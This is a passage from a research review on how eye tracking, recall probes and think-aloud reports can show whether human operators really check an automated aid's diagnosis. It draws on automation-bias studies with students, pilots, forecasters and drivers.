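The limit might also make people concentrate, because they know that each number will soon vanish. That could remove the inattention that the experiment is meant to study. A third group, who could look at every value for as long as they liked throughout the session, would show whether this had happened. The experiment would need about 75 people in each of the two main groups to have an 80 percent chance of finding a fall in detection from 62.5 to 40 percent.

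### Comparing people with their own baseline

Comparing a look with the same person's usual looks removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose one operator normally spends 300 milliseconds on a gauge and another spends 700. On the false diagnosis, the first spends 450 and the second 600. The second seems more thorough if we compare raw times, but only the first looked longer than usual, as the successful AutoCAMS students did.

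A baseline removes stable differences between people, such as those between pilots and novices, but it does not show why someone slowed down. The first operator may have noticed the conflict or just had trouble reading the number. Cases with a correct diagnosis and equally unfamiliar or hard-to-read values would help distinguish these explanations, because those cases would contain no conflict.

### Pupils and brain responses

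The pupil widens with mental effort, so a wider pupil during a look at the gauge could mean that the operator is working something out. But the pupil also responds to light and surprise, and it changes more slowly than the eye moves. If she looks from a bright message to a dark gauge, her pupil will widen even without mental effort. Effort also isn't specific to checking, since she could be planning how to start the backup pump.

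Brain recordings could in principle be more specific. Researchers can place electrodes on the scalp and line up the electrical signal with the start of each fixation. If the response to a contradictory value differs from the response to an expected one, the brain has registered the difference, even when the operator says nothing. But the response to a single fixation is small compared with the background noise. Averaging over 100 similar fixations reduces the noise to about a tenth, but an operator can be surprised by her first false diagnosis only once. Fixations also follow one another so quickly that the brain responses overlap. The method is therefore better suited to studying how a group processes conflicting values than to determining whether one operator checked one gauge.

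### Signs of disengagement

Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, looked for signs that a supervisor's attention is lapsing before anything happens. Twelve volunteers monitored a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, it made a significant change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps. The autopilot was supposed to make each change in the same direction as the previous one, and the volunteers judged whether it had. The researchers assumed that longer waits between changes would make people disengage.

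After longer waits, people responded more slowly but about as accurately. The researchers analysed eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when the display showed only small random fluctuations. The estimates imply that people made about 10 percent fewer saccades and 9 percent fewer fixations after the longest wait than after the shortest. Their total fixation time rose by about 3 percent, so each fixation lasted longer on average.

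As the session went on, by contrast, fixations became shorter, and people blinked more often and for longer. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, but this result became uncertain when the analysis allowed the change to differ between people. Ficarella and colleagues interpret the earlier pattern as disengagement and this one as declining vigilance. If they are right, two kinds of inattention change fixation time in opposite directions, and a person's baseline from the start of a shift may be out of date an hour later.

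The researchers also trained a classifier for each person to predict from eye data whether the next response would be fast or slow. At best, accuracy was 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The number of saccades, fixation duration and blink duration contributed most to accuracy. Pupil size was also an input but contributed less.

These signals may be too weak to support a judgment about a single look. The study also left out trials in which people didn't respond, which may have included the worst lapses. The recordings used for prediction stopped when the autopilot's change began, so they can indicate how engaged someone was beforehand but not what they took in when they looked at the new value.

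## Can people recall what they looked at?

If the plant operator looked at the flow gauge but cannot say afterwards what it read, she may never have taken in the value, or she may have taken it in and forgotten it. Much of the evidence for looking without seeing depends on telling these two failures apart.

### Questions after a task and during it

The simplest way to test recall is to ask people after the task, as in the test where drivers tried to recognise billboards they had passed. Minutes can pass between the look and the question, and what the person sees or decides in that time can affect the answer.

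In 1988, the engineer Mica Endsley introduced a method that shortens this delay, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The researcher freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks what was happening at that moment, then usually lets the task continue. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the most common way to measure situation awareness, or how well people know what is going on around them. Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding their meaning, and projecting what will happen next.

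At the plant, a freeze probe for a value could be "What is the flow through pump 2?", and a probe for its meaning could be "Is pump 2 moving enough water to cool the plant?" An operator who answers "40" and then "no" has encoded the reading without understanding that it contradicts the aid.

Questions about meaning often require people to combine several pieces of information. In *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*, Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020) hid forecasters' displays and gave them a blank map. For one question, the forecasters had to click on "areas with conditions associated with flash flooding at the current time". This required combining information from displays of radar images, simulated water flow, how rare the rainfall was, and how the rainfall compared with the amount that could cause flash flooding. The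 researchers scored each answer by how close the clicks were to the correct places.

### Stopping the simulation at a false diagnosis

In *Automation*, Skitka defines commission errors as cases where people follow an automated directive either without verifying it or despite contradictory information. In one of her experiments, 40 students worked with an aid they knew to be fallible and gauges they knew to be always accurate. They still made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six. These counts don't show how often the students failed to read the gauge and how often they read it but followed the aid anyway.

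In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 11 students opened every value they needed and still accepted a false diagnosis. To try to separate the explanations, the researchers repeated the task in a second experiment with 88 new engineering students and questioned them at the moment of decision.

The students supervised the same simulated life-support system, with an aid that automatically carried out the repair plan once they agreed to it. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected this last diagnosis. The researchers had told everyone to expect five blocks of 30 minutes, so that even those who worked for only one block could not anticipate the end.

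The researchers asked students which fault the aid had proposed, which values they had checked, and how the critical values related to one another. The last question mattered because some faults can be told apart only by comparing two readings. The researchers could compare each answer with the click log and the true state of the system.

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the false diagnosis, as did two of the 44 who had. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary values while the aid was correct, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it got more diagnoses right, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before.

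Of the 11 students who followed the false advice, 6 had left at least one necessary value unopened and 5 had opened them all. Four of these five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the false diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two values, although he had opened both. The fifth knew all the contradictory information but could give no clear reason for following the aid. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the necessary values they had checked.

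Manzey and colleagues conclude that commission errors have three sources. The table shows how many cases support each one, with a Wilson interval for its share of the 11 errors:

| Source of the error | What the student did | Cases | Plausible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | Did not open every necessary value | 6 | 28 to 79 percent |
| Inattentive processing | Opened everything but could not report it correctly | 4 | 15 to 65 percent |
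| Discounting | Opened everything, reported it correctly and still followed the aid | 1 | 2 to 38 percent |

The evidence for inattentive processing, the addition to Skitka's two explanations, comes from four people. The intervals are too wide to show which source is the most common. The categories may also overlap. A student who skipped one value could have noticed and dismissed a contradiction in another, but would still count as an incomplete checker.

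The experiment also showed no sign that a long run of correct diagnoses made students less attentive. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the false diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. If attention had declined as checking became routine, the longer run should have led to more errors. But the numbers are small, and the aid had already been right throughout the students' training, so a routine may have formed before the session began.

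### Why the students who caught the error remembered more

If recall were unrelated to catching the error, a gap as large as 4 out of 5 against 4 out of 77 would occur about once in 5,000 times (Fisher's exact test), so chance is a poor explanation. But the students who caught the error had several advantages in the memory test that don't depend on how attentively they first read the values.

A reading that contradicts the aid is surprising, and people tend to remember surprises. In the first experiment, students who caught the false diagnosis also spent longer on each value. They may have encoded the values no better than the other students at first, then noticed that something was wrong and gone over them again. In that case, their good recall would result from detecting the error.

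The students could also have worked out some answers without remembering them. For example, a student who has identified the real fault as a blocked nitrogen valve can infer that the flow was low. A student who believes the aid's diagnosis can reason in the same way and arrive at the standard flow, which is the wrong answer.

A better comparison would be with students who checked everything and correctly found nothing wrong. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation only after false diagnoses, so they could not measure how well people remember unremarkable values. Suppose that attentive students forget at least one such value 60 percent of the time. Four or more out of five would then fail the test in about a third of experiments, even if all five had read everything properly. If they forget one only 5 percent of the time, as the students who caught the error did, four failures in five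 would be nearly impossible. Without knowing the actual rate, we can't tell whether the four cases are evidence of inattention.

Some students may also have worse memories than others. De Winter and colleagues describe a study by Durso and colleagues of 89 people doing an air traffic control task. Once the researchers had taken into account people's scores on standard cognitive and other tests, freeze probes improved their prediction of performance too little to be included. People with a good working memory may do better at both the task and the probes, whatever they attended to at the time.

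### Remembering what the diagnosis implied

The three students who reported a standard nitrogen flow gave a specific wrong answer, which should be more informative than "I don't know". It fits the looking-but-not-seeing account, because students who hadn't registered the flow could have inferred it from the diagnosis. But they might also have misread the flow because they expected it to be standard, or read it correctly and misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. Or they might have guessed the standard level because it was usual.

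The questions may have encouraged students to reconstruct the values rather than remember them. Manzey and colleagues list the question about the aid's diagnosis first. If they also asked it first, students had just recalled the diagnosis when they tried to remember the values. Stopping the simulation just after a student accepted the aid's advice may also have suggested that something was wrong, and given the student a reason to make the decision look sensible.

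Pilots can remember seeing confirming evidence that never existed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator. The other engine indications were normal, but the pilots shut the engine down. When they later explained their decision, some remembered seeing other signs of a fire.

These pilots could not have encoded the signs and then forgotten them, so their memories must have come from knowing what usually accompanies an engine fire, or from a wish to justify the shutdown. This makes it plausible that the three students also reconstructed the nitrogen flow, but it doesn't show whether they had once known the true value. Both the pilots and the students may have filled a gap in memory without overwriting a correct one.

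The pilots' mistake also matters for post-trial interviews. If an interviewer asks the plant operator why she accepted the diagnosis, she might say that the flow was close to zero. Without a log of the gauge, her answer would seem to show that she had verified the diagnosis and that the gauge was faulty.

### Seen and forgotten

Jeremy Wolfe argued in 1999 that some apparent failures to see are failures of memory, which he called inattentional amnesia. In experiments on inattentional blindness, people are asked about an unexpected object after it has gone. They may have seen it in some form but, without attending to it, formed no memory that lasted until the question.

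The idea is hard to test by asking people, because someone who had an experience and forgot it will give the same answer as someone who never had it. Indirect tests can help a little. The experiments with masked words and the red line showed that people can process something they don't remember or report, but they didn't show that people had consciously seen it.

Whether the operator has verified the diagnosis depends on when she forgets the reading. If she registers 40 and loses it before she thinks of the diagnosis, she has not verified anything. If she compares 40 with the diagnosis, decides that the gauge is stuck and then forgets the number, she has verified the diagnosis. She would fail a recall probe after her decision in both cases. The probe could therefore misclassify discounting as inattentive processing, and some of the four students whose recall failed may have been discounters,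 like the one Manzey and colleagues identified.

### How an experiment could separate the explanations

Researchers could vary the time between the look and the question. At the plant, they could blank the display either half a second or 20 seconds after an operator's eyes leave the flow gauge. Suppose 40 percent of operators can't report the flow after half a second and 70 percent can't after 20 seconds. Forgetting during the longer delay would explain the extra 30 percentage points. At most 40 percent would have failed to encode the value, and fewer if some operators forgot it within half a second.

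Such a delay can also occur while people are answering. In a 1998 experiment by Gugerty, cited by de Winter and colleagues, people reported the positions of cars after a driving simulation stopped. They took 14 seconds to report all of them and forgot some while doing so. A researcher who mainly wants to know about the flow gauge should ask about it first.

Researchers can choose gauge values that help them identify guesses and reconstructions. Suppose a partly closed valve has reduced the flow from its usual 40 litres a minute to 25, and the aid falsely reports that the pump has failed. An operator who answers "25" has almost certainly read the gauge. An answer of "40" suggests that she guessed the usual value, and "close to zero" suggests that the diagnosis influenced her. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the standard flow was both an obvious guess and the value implied by the diagnosis,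 so the researchers could not tell from the answers whether participants had guessed or been influenced by the diagnosis.

An operator who answers "close to zero" may still have misread the gauge or reconstructed the value later. To tell which, the researchers could show half of the operators the aid's message only after they have looked away from the gauge, so that it could not affect how they read the number. If "close to zero" was just as common in this group as in the other half, the answer probably arose in memory.

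### Longer looks at the items people recalled

In *Tracking pilot interactions with flight management systems through eye movements* (2001), Diez and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and tested their recall during simulated flights. According to Sarter, five Boeing 777 pilots flew two scenarios, of 50 and 30 minutes, on a desktop simulator of the Boeing 747-400. The experimenters interrupted them six times and asked them to recall as much as they could about the flight, as well as the values on specific instruments.

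The pilots were quite accurate about altitude, airspeed, engine power and position, but much less accurate about the automatic modes. They could say whether some mode was active but not which one, especially for the vertical navigation modes. There was also a trend for fixations to last 200 to 300 milliseconds longer on indications that the pilots later recalled correctly.

The trend is what we would expect if longer fixations help people encode a value, but differences between instruments could also explain it. In the study of 747 pilots and out-of-place modes, glances at the mode annunciator were on average 0.2 seconds shorter than glances at the rest of the primary flight display. If Diez and colleagues' pilots mostly recalled altitudes and airspeeds and mostly forgot modes, that difference alone would produce a gap of about 0.2 seconds. To rule this out, the researchers would have to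 compare looks at the same instrument, such as looks at recalled and forgotten modes, but five pilots would provide few such cases.

Poor recall of modes may not be a case of looking without seeing either, because pilots rarely look at the annunciator and may not have looked at the current mode before an interruption. They also have less need to remember a mode than an altitude they have agreed with air traffic control, because the mode stays on display until it changes. But after the first interruption the pilots knew what kind of questions to expect, and they still could not name the modes.

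### Gaze scores compared with freeze probes

If longer or better-timed looks go with better recall, researchers might be able to estimate situation awareness from gaze alone, without interrupting anyone. Moore and Gugerty's 2010 study of air traffic controllers offers some support. According to de Winter and colleagues, controllers in that study who spent a larger share of their time fixating important aircraft performed better and answered more freeze probes correctly.

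Argyle and colleagues looked for the same relationship among 18 professional weather forecasters, who had 19 years of experience on average. The forecasters had up to seven minutes to assess the risk of flash floods from data on real storms. The screen showed four maps, and in some trials an automated tool could draw white outlines around areas at risk. In a regression analysis, gaze measures were moderately related to scores on the freeze probes.

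That relationship is weak evidence about verification. Each map was a single area of interest, so a long look at a map does not show which part the forecaster was studying. The tool also drew its outlines wherever the values on one of the other maps passed a threshold, so a forecaster who compared the outlines with that map would only have confirmed that the tool had applied its threshold correctly. An independent check would have required the radar or river-flow map.

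De Winter and colleagues made the most direct comparison between gaze and recall. They asked 86 university students to watch six dials with moving pointers and press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. After each of seven 90-second videos, the screen went blank and the students drew the position of every pointer on a sheet of paper. The researchers calculated three scores for each student:

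- **Performance:** the share of crossings for which the student pressed the bar within half a second before or after.
- **Gaze:** the share of crossings for which the student fixated the right dial within the same one-second period.
- **Recall:** the share of the 42 pointers that the student drew on the correct side of the threshold.

Performance correlated more strongly with gaze (0.78) than with recall (0.20). De Winter and colleagues conclude that gaze, combined with a record of what the display was doing, is the better measure of situation awareness.

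Students' recall was hardly better than guessing, with an average score of 57.7 percent where guessing would give 50. After the usual correction for guessing, this means they knew the position of about 15 percent of the pointers, or roughly one dial in six. That dial may often have been the one they were looking at when the screen went blank. Their average confidence rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

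Scores this close to guessing contain a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation with performance. If every student had a 57.7 percent chance of getting each pointer right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points, and the actual figure was 8.6. Most of the differences in recall between students were therefore probably random, and even a perfect measure of awareness would have correlated weakly with the recall scores. A longer or easier memory test might have predicted performance better.

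The gaze score, by contrast, had an advantage because it covered the same events and the same one-second periods as the performance score. Responding to a crossing on time is hard without looking at the dial, so looking at the right moment was almost part of the task. The pointers' final positions had no bearing on performance, and the students had little reason to remember them.

The gaze score did not fully predict whether students responded to individual crossings. Students pressed the bar for 61 percent of crossings when they looked at the right dial and for 28 percent when they did not. Almost two-fifths of well-timed looks therefore came without a response, even though noticing a crossing takes little more than a look. The presses without a look could reflect peripheral vision, but they may also be accidental matches. A pointer crossed a threshold about once a second, so a press meant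 for one dial could count as a response to another.

De Winter and colleagues' experiment shows that gaze can predict performance better than a difficult memory test, but it does not show that gaze can replace evidence of what people took in. Catching a false diagnosis also takes more than noticing that a pointer has moved past a line. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that drivers can look at a hazard without attending to it, and they call for research on more complex supervisory tasks.

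### Information people don't need to remember

Freeze probes also put people at a disadvantage by removing displays they would normally consult. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Walker and colleagues of a planning task done over voice, video or a data link. Freeze-probe scores got worse as the communication systems got richer, probably because richer systems hold more of the information and people need to remember less of it. A researcher who relied on the probes could conclude that the most basic system was the best.

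Likewise, an operator who can look at a flow gauge again whenever she likes may read 40, compare it with the diagnosis and forget the number. The brick sorters in virtual reality also stopped noticing a brick's height once they no longer needed it. Asking her what the reading meant may therefore be fairer than asking for the value, because she might remember that pump 2 was working after she has forgotten the exact flow.

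In response to several objections to the technique, Endsley found that the length of the interruption had only a minor effect on scores. She also argued that people can retrieve information they processed automatically, that multiple-choice questions make this easier, and that people who expect questions are more likely to memorise the answers. But this memorising is a problem for studies of checking, because it means that the probes change what people do.

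### How probes change later scanning

An operator who expects another question about the flow may read the gauge more often and more carefully, and so remember the reading better. The link between gaze and recall could then be stronger than in ordinary work, where nobody asks about the flow.

The interruption also affects gaze. When the displays come back, the operator has to find out what has changed, so she will probably look around the panel more widely than usual. A researcher who counts those looks as verification would overestimate how much she checks. In a 2004 experiment cited by de Winter and colleagues, McGowan and Banbury found that people performed a task worse with freeze probes than without.

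Manzey and colleagues avoided these effects by stopping the simulation only once and ending the session there. But this gave them only one set of answers per student, and only five sets from students who had checked everything and missed the error. Researchers who need several freezes could include a group they never interrupt. If the interrupted group looks at the flow gauge more often or catches more false diagnoses, the probes have changed the checking they were supposed to measure.

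## What do think-aloud reports add to gaze data?

If the plant operator recalls that the flow gauge read 40, she probably took in the value, but her answer does not show whether she compared it with the aid's diagnosis. To find out, researchers can ask her to describe what she was thinking. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* gives a similar reason for adding such reports to eye tracking in studies of second-language reading. A series of fixations does not by itself show whether a reader is summarising the text or comparing parts of it.

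### Three ways to collect a report

In a concurrent think-aloud, the operator says what she is thinking while she works. In a retrospective think-aloud, she works in silence and describes her thoughts afterwards. In a gaze-cued retrospective think-aloud, researchers help her remember by replaying a recording of the screen with a moving mark that shows where she was looking.

| Method | What the person sees while speaking | When they speak | What may distort the report |
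|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent | The live display | During the task | Talking takes time and attention, and people may fall silent when the task gets hard. |
| Retrospective | No recording of the task | After the task | People may forget thoughts or make up plausible ones. |
| Gaze-cued retrospective | A recording with their gaze marked on it | After the task | People may describe the recording and not their memories. |

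*Uncovering cognitive processes* (Van Gog, Kester and colleagues, 2009) traces some of these differences to memory. A concurrent report draws on working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. After a longer task, people have to retrieve their thoughts from long-term memory and may omit some or report thoughts they never had. A retrospective report is therefore most trustworthy after a very short task, such as a single diagnosis.

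A concurrent report avoids most of this forgetting, but speech is much slower than the eyes. At 150 words a minute, the operator would need four seconds to say "The flow is forty, so the pump must be working". That is enough time for ten looks of 400 milliseconds, so she can't comment on each one. An experienced operator may also check the flow properly without mentioning it if the comparison has become automatic. Van Gog and colleagues cite Feldon's finding that experts leave out automated steps when they describe what they do.

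### Which reports can researchers trust?

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged the idea that people can explain their own behaviour. According to *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), Nisbett and Wilson showed that people who described their motives afterwards were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced them. People may therefore explain their own behaviour much as they would a stranger's, by thinking of a plausible cause.

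An experiment at the plant could test this. Suppose half of the operators use an aid that has been right 50 times, and the other half use one that has been right 5 times. In the first group, 60 percent accept a false diagnosis, compared with 35 percent in the second. If the operators in the first group say they accepted it because "the flow looked low", and none of them mentions the aid's record, they have overlooked a cause that the experiment shows affected their decisions.

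Ericsson and Simon argued that psychologists should not reject all verbal reports because some are inaccurate. In their account, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. People gave inaccurate reports when they were asked about things they had never attended to and had to infer an answer.

Ericsson and Simon's theory distinguishes reports by how much extra thinking they require. An operator who murmurs "forty" as she reads a digital gauge is only voicing words she already has in mind (Level 1). If she describes the position of a needle, she has to put an image into words (Level 2), which takes longer but does not require her to attend to anything new. Explaining her thoughts, or picking out particular kinds of thought to report, takes further mental work (Level 3). Ericsson and Simon give the example of drivers who have to report every hazard they perceive,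 and so must keep judging what counts as one. Asking the operator to say whenever she checks a reading would have a similar effect, and would also remind her to check.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson were concerned with causes, while Ericsson and Simon defended reports of what people were thinking about and accepted that people may not have access to the reasons for their actions. Both positions are therefore reasons not to ask "Why did you accept the diagnosis?" On Ericsson and Simon's account, it is safer to ask, soon after the decision, "What were you thinking before you accepted it?"

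A specific answer is also better evidence than a general one. Ericsson and Simon imagine asking someone whether they solved a problem by dividing it into subgoals. The person could say yes without remembering anything about the solution. But if they describe particular subgoals that fit the other evidence, it is hard to explain the answer unless they remember them. Ericsson and Simon point out that a researcher would need to hear the solution, not just see a raised hand, before accepting that someone had solved a problem. Likewise, an operator's yes to "Did you verify the diagnosis?" doesn't prove that she verified it.

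Questions about a whole session are risky for the same reason. Ericsson and Simon note that people remember little about their thoughts on individual trials, and that repeated thoughts tend to become automatic. If researchers asked the AutoCAMS students how they had checked 19 diagnoses, the students might just describe the procedure they had learned in training.

### Does talking change how people check?

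Even an accurate concurrent report could mislead researchers if talking made people check differently. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who worked in silence. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarizes the results as showing that simply voicing thoughts did not affect performance, while having to explain them improved it. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

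This supports Ericsson and Simon's theory, although Ericsson co-authored both the theory and the test. An average near zero could also hide effects in particular tasks, and *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* mentions some evidence that the effect varies by task. Checking an aid that is nearly always right may be one of those tasks. An operator who has to say "forty" aloud is unlikely to open the reading and ignore it, so talking might remove the inattention that the researchers want to study.

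*What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, lists several ways thinking aloud could alter a physician's reasoning. Talking may take attention away from the diagnosis, but hearing their own words may help physicians remember information, and reflecting more may lead them to new conclusions. Physicians may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Operators have a similar reason to sound careful when they know a researcher is listening.

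The effect of thinking aloud may depend on the instruction. The radiologists in Berbaum and colleagues' study made fewer misses when they talked, but they had to say what they were focusing on. That is closer to asking for a running commentary on their behaviour than to the neutral instruction that Ericsson and Simon recommend.

Researchers can measure how thinking aloud affects checking by including a group that works in silence. If 80 percent of the talking operators who look at the flow gauge detect the error, compared with 62.5 percent of the silent ones, the reports probably describe more careful checking than usual. Researchers should also compare looking times, because Fox and colleagues found that people tended to take longer when they gave verbal reports. A long look at a gauge may only mean that the operator was finishing a sentence.

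### Do people know where they looked?

Ericsson and Simon mention gaze direction as an example of something people often don't attend to. People must observe their own behaviour to report it.

Two later studies tested how well people know their own eye movements. Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016) showed people a scene for three seconds and then asked them to click on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Participants did better than chance, but with natural scenes they were no more accurate than when guessing where someone else would look. They could have done this well by knowing which parts of a scene usually attract attention, without remembering their own fixations.

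Clarke and colleagues (2017) showed participants the path their own eyes had taken during a search, next to another person's. Participants could pick out their own path only if the other person had been searching for a different object. In another experiment, participants viewed a scene, named objects from it and then said whether they had looked directly at particular objects. Their answers depended mainly on whether they had named the object, not on whether they had looked directly at it.

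If this also holds for control panels, an operator who remembers the flow reading will tend to believe that she looked at the gauge, even if she picked it up in peripheral vision. One who looked at the gauge while thinking about the backup pump may sincerely deny having looked. When the report and the eye tracker disagree, researchers should rely on the tracker for where she looked and use her report for what she thought about the gauge.

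### Comparing reports with recorded gaze

People may still remember which objects they dealt with, and in what order, without remembering each fixation. *The Validity of the Stimulated Retrospective Think-Aloud Method as Measured by Eye Tracking* (Guan, Lee and colleagues, 2006) compared retrospective reports with recordings of people's eye movements during computer tasks. People described objects in the order they had attended to them. The match was about as good for complex tasks as for simple ones, and people seldom described things they had not attended to.

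An account can be in the right order and still leave out most of what happened. Suppose the operator looks at flow, outlet pressure, motor current and tank level, then later says, "I looked at the flow and then the tank." The order is correct, but she has omitted half of the values. Guan and colleagues examined two cases of omission and found that when people struggled with a task, their reports became sparse and abstract. A vague report may therefore be a sign of difficulty, but it gives little detail about the moments researchers would most like to understand.

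Correct order is also weaker evidence in some settings than in others. The reports were "stimulated", meaning that people had a reminder of the task while they spoke. A screen recording shows events in sequence, so it could supply some of the order. A standard procedure at the plant could do the same. If operators always read the flow before the tank level, an operator who remembers nothing about this occasion can still describe the usual sequence.

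Tamara van Gog and colleagues compared the reporting methods directly in 2005, with 26 people who looked for faults in simulated electrical circuits. As Van Gog (2006), in *Uncovering the problem-solving process to design effective worked examples*, describes the experiment, each person solved two problems with each method. In the gaze-cued version, people watched a replay of their eye movements, mouse clicks and key presses on top of the original task. The researchers then counted how often people gave four kinds of information:

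| Kind of information | Methods that produced more of it than uncued retrospective reports |
|---|---|
| Actions the person took | Concurrent and gaze-cued |
| Why: the principles behind a step | Concurrent |
| How: the strategies the person used | Concurrent and gaze-cued |
| Metacognitive: thoughts about their own thinking | Gaze-cued |

Concurrent reports contained more about principles and strategies than uncued retrospective ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. For studies of checking, the row on principles probably matters most. An operator who says "a failed pump would move almost nothing" is giving the principle that makes the flow reading relevant. The gaze cue had no clear benefit for this kind of information.

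These counts measure how much people said, not whether it was accurate. Someone who fills gaps with plausible guesses would score higher than someone who admits forgetting. To compare accuracy, researchers would need an independent record of what people had been thinking, which they don't have.

In another part of the experiment, people thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Van Gog compared the five most expert participants with the five least expert on one problem. In the first phase, while getting to know the problem, the experts directed a larger share of their fixations at a major component related to the fault than the novices did. The verbal reports gave a better general idea of what people were thinking, but did not always show how they divided their attention between components. The comparison is tentative because it covers only ten people and one problem, but it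 illustrates how gaze data can fill gaps in a verbal report.

The less expert participants tended to dislike thinking aloud during the task and to prefer the gaze-cued method. This is a problem for studies of missed errors, because people who struggle with a diagnosis may be the least able to describe their thinking while they make it.

### Does a gaze replay help people remember?

Because the gaze-cued reports in this experiment came with a recording of mouse and keyboard actions as well as eye movements, any benefit could have come from seeing the actions again. Elling, Lentz and de Jong (2011), in *Retrospective think-aloud method*, tested the effect of adding eye movements to the recording. People used websites and then described their thoughts while watching a recording with or without their eye movements shown on it. The researchers expected the eye movements to prompt more remarks,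 but found no differences in the number or kinds of usability problems the reports revealed, or in how the problems were detected.

They suggest that people may find watching their own eye movements confronting and distracting. Their questions were also rather general, and they think the replay might help more if the interviewer asked about particular looks. *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026) found that 26 students reporting their thoughts about educational videos gave the most information when they saw the video again with their gaze marked on it. Like Van Gog's experiment, it measured the amount of information, which can rise without revealing more usability problems.

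A gaze replay may help the operator remember what she was doing, but it also means her report is no longer independent of the gaze data. If she sees the gaze mark on the flow gauge and says, "Here I was checking the flow", she may only be describing the recording. Suppose a calibration error places the mark on the flow gauge when she was looking at the pressure gauge next to it. People are poor at recognising their own eye movements, so she could easily accept the mark and explain a look that never happened. Her report would then appear to confirm an incorrect gaze record.

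The converging measures described earlier are useful because their errors have different causes. But a gaze-cued report, which a participant gives while watching a replay of her gaze, inherits the errors of the gaze record, so it can't independently confirm where she looked. It is better evidence of things the replay doesn't show. If she says, "I thought that gauge was stuck, because it stuck last month", she couldn't have got this idea from the gaze mark on the replay, although she might still have thought of it only while watching.

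Researchers can reduce the problem by collecting an uncued report first and transcribing any later additions separately. They should also hide the readings in the replay. Otherwise, an operator who never registered the flow value can see 40 in the recording and report it as a memory. To measure how suggestible people are, researchers could include a few short clips showing another operator's gaze. If people explain these looks as readily as their own, their explanations of their own looks deserve little weight.

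### What the drivers thought the car would do

Reports are more useful when the same gaze record could mean two quite different things. In the Volvo test-track experiments, some drivers crashed into an obstacle while looking at it. Gustavsson and colleagues interviewed the drivers afterwards (*What were they thinking?*, 2018). According to Pipkorn and colleagues' summary, almost all of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77 percent said they had not realised they needed to act or had realised it too late. If both results cover the same drivers, at least 72 percent gave both answers.

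Of the drivers who avoided the obstacle, 85 percent said they had realised that they needed to act, though some realised it late. By the same calculation, at least 59 percent of the drivers who avoided it had expected the car to act, or had been unsure whether it would, and still realised that they had to intervene. The drivers who crashed and those who did not may therefore have differed less in what they first expected than in whether they gave up that expectation in time.

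Think-aloud reports can reveal what drivers noticed and what they expected the car to do, which gaze data alone cannot show. A driver who says, "I saw the car in the lane and thought we would brake", may need different help from one who says, "I didn't notice anything until we hit it". A louder warning might draw the second driver's attention to the obstacle, but the first driver already knows the obstacle is there and needs to learn that the car will not brake.

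A driver who says "I didn't realise I had to act" may not have recognised the danger, or may have recognised it and expected the car to respond. To tell which, an interviewer would need to ask separately when the driver first saw the obstacle, what they thought the car would do, and when they decided to intervene. Researchers can then check the answers against other data. For example, Pipkorn and colleagues used video to identify when each driver first appeared surprised. A driver who claims to have recognised the danger early but showed no reaction until the last moment may be mistaken.

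The drivers' expectations are harder to verify. Some may have consciously thought "the car will brake". Others may not have thought about it in the three seconds before the crash, and worked out afterwards that they must have expected the car to act because they had done nothing themselves. Under Ericsson and Simon's theory, the first group's answer would be a report and the second group's an inference. The crash gave drivers a reason to look for an explanation. A simulator study could avoid this by blanking the screen one second before impact and asking drivers what they expected to happen next, before they knew whether they would crash.

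### Coding what people say

To compare reports with gaze, researchers have to decide which step each remark supports. Suppose a high-temperature alarm comes on at the plant, and the aid reports a faulty temperature sensor. In fact, a valve is partly blocked, and the coolant flow has fallen from 40 to 15 litres a minute. A faulty sensor would not reduce the flow, so the flow gauge contradicts the aid. Three operators describe their thoughts:

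| Remark | Step it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked the flow." | Attending to the gauge, at most | Whether the operator took in the value |
| "The flow was low." | Encoding the value | Whether the operator compared it with the diagnosis |
| "The flow was low, so the diagnosis was wrong." | Comparing, and understanding the conflict | Whether the operator thought this before deciding |

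The remark "I checked the flow" is the easiest to misinterpret as evidence of verification, because people also say they checked a gauge when they only looked at it. A coding rule should therefore depend on what the operator says about the reading, not on verbs such as "checked" or "verified".

Researchers can learn more from each remark by comparing it with the other records. If an operator says that the flow was low and had fixated the gauge while it read 15, her remark supports encoding. If she never looked at the gauge, she may have guessed from the temperature alarm. If the log shows that the flow was still 40 at the time, her remark is false and counts against encoding. An operator who says only that the flow was low but also rejects the diagnosis has probably made the comparison without saying so.

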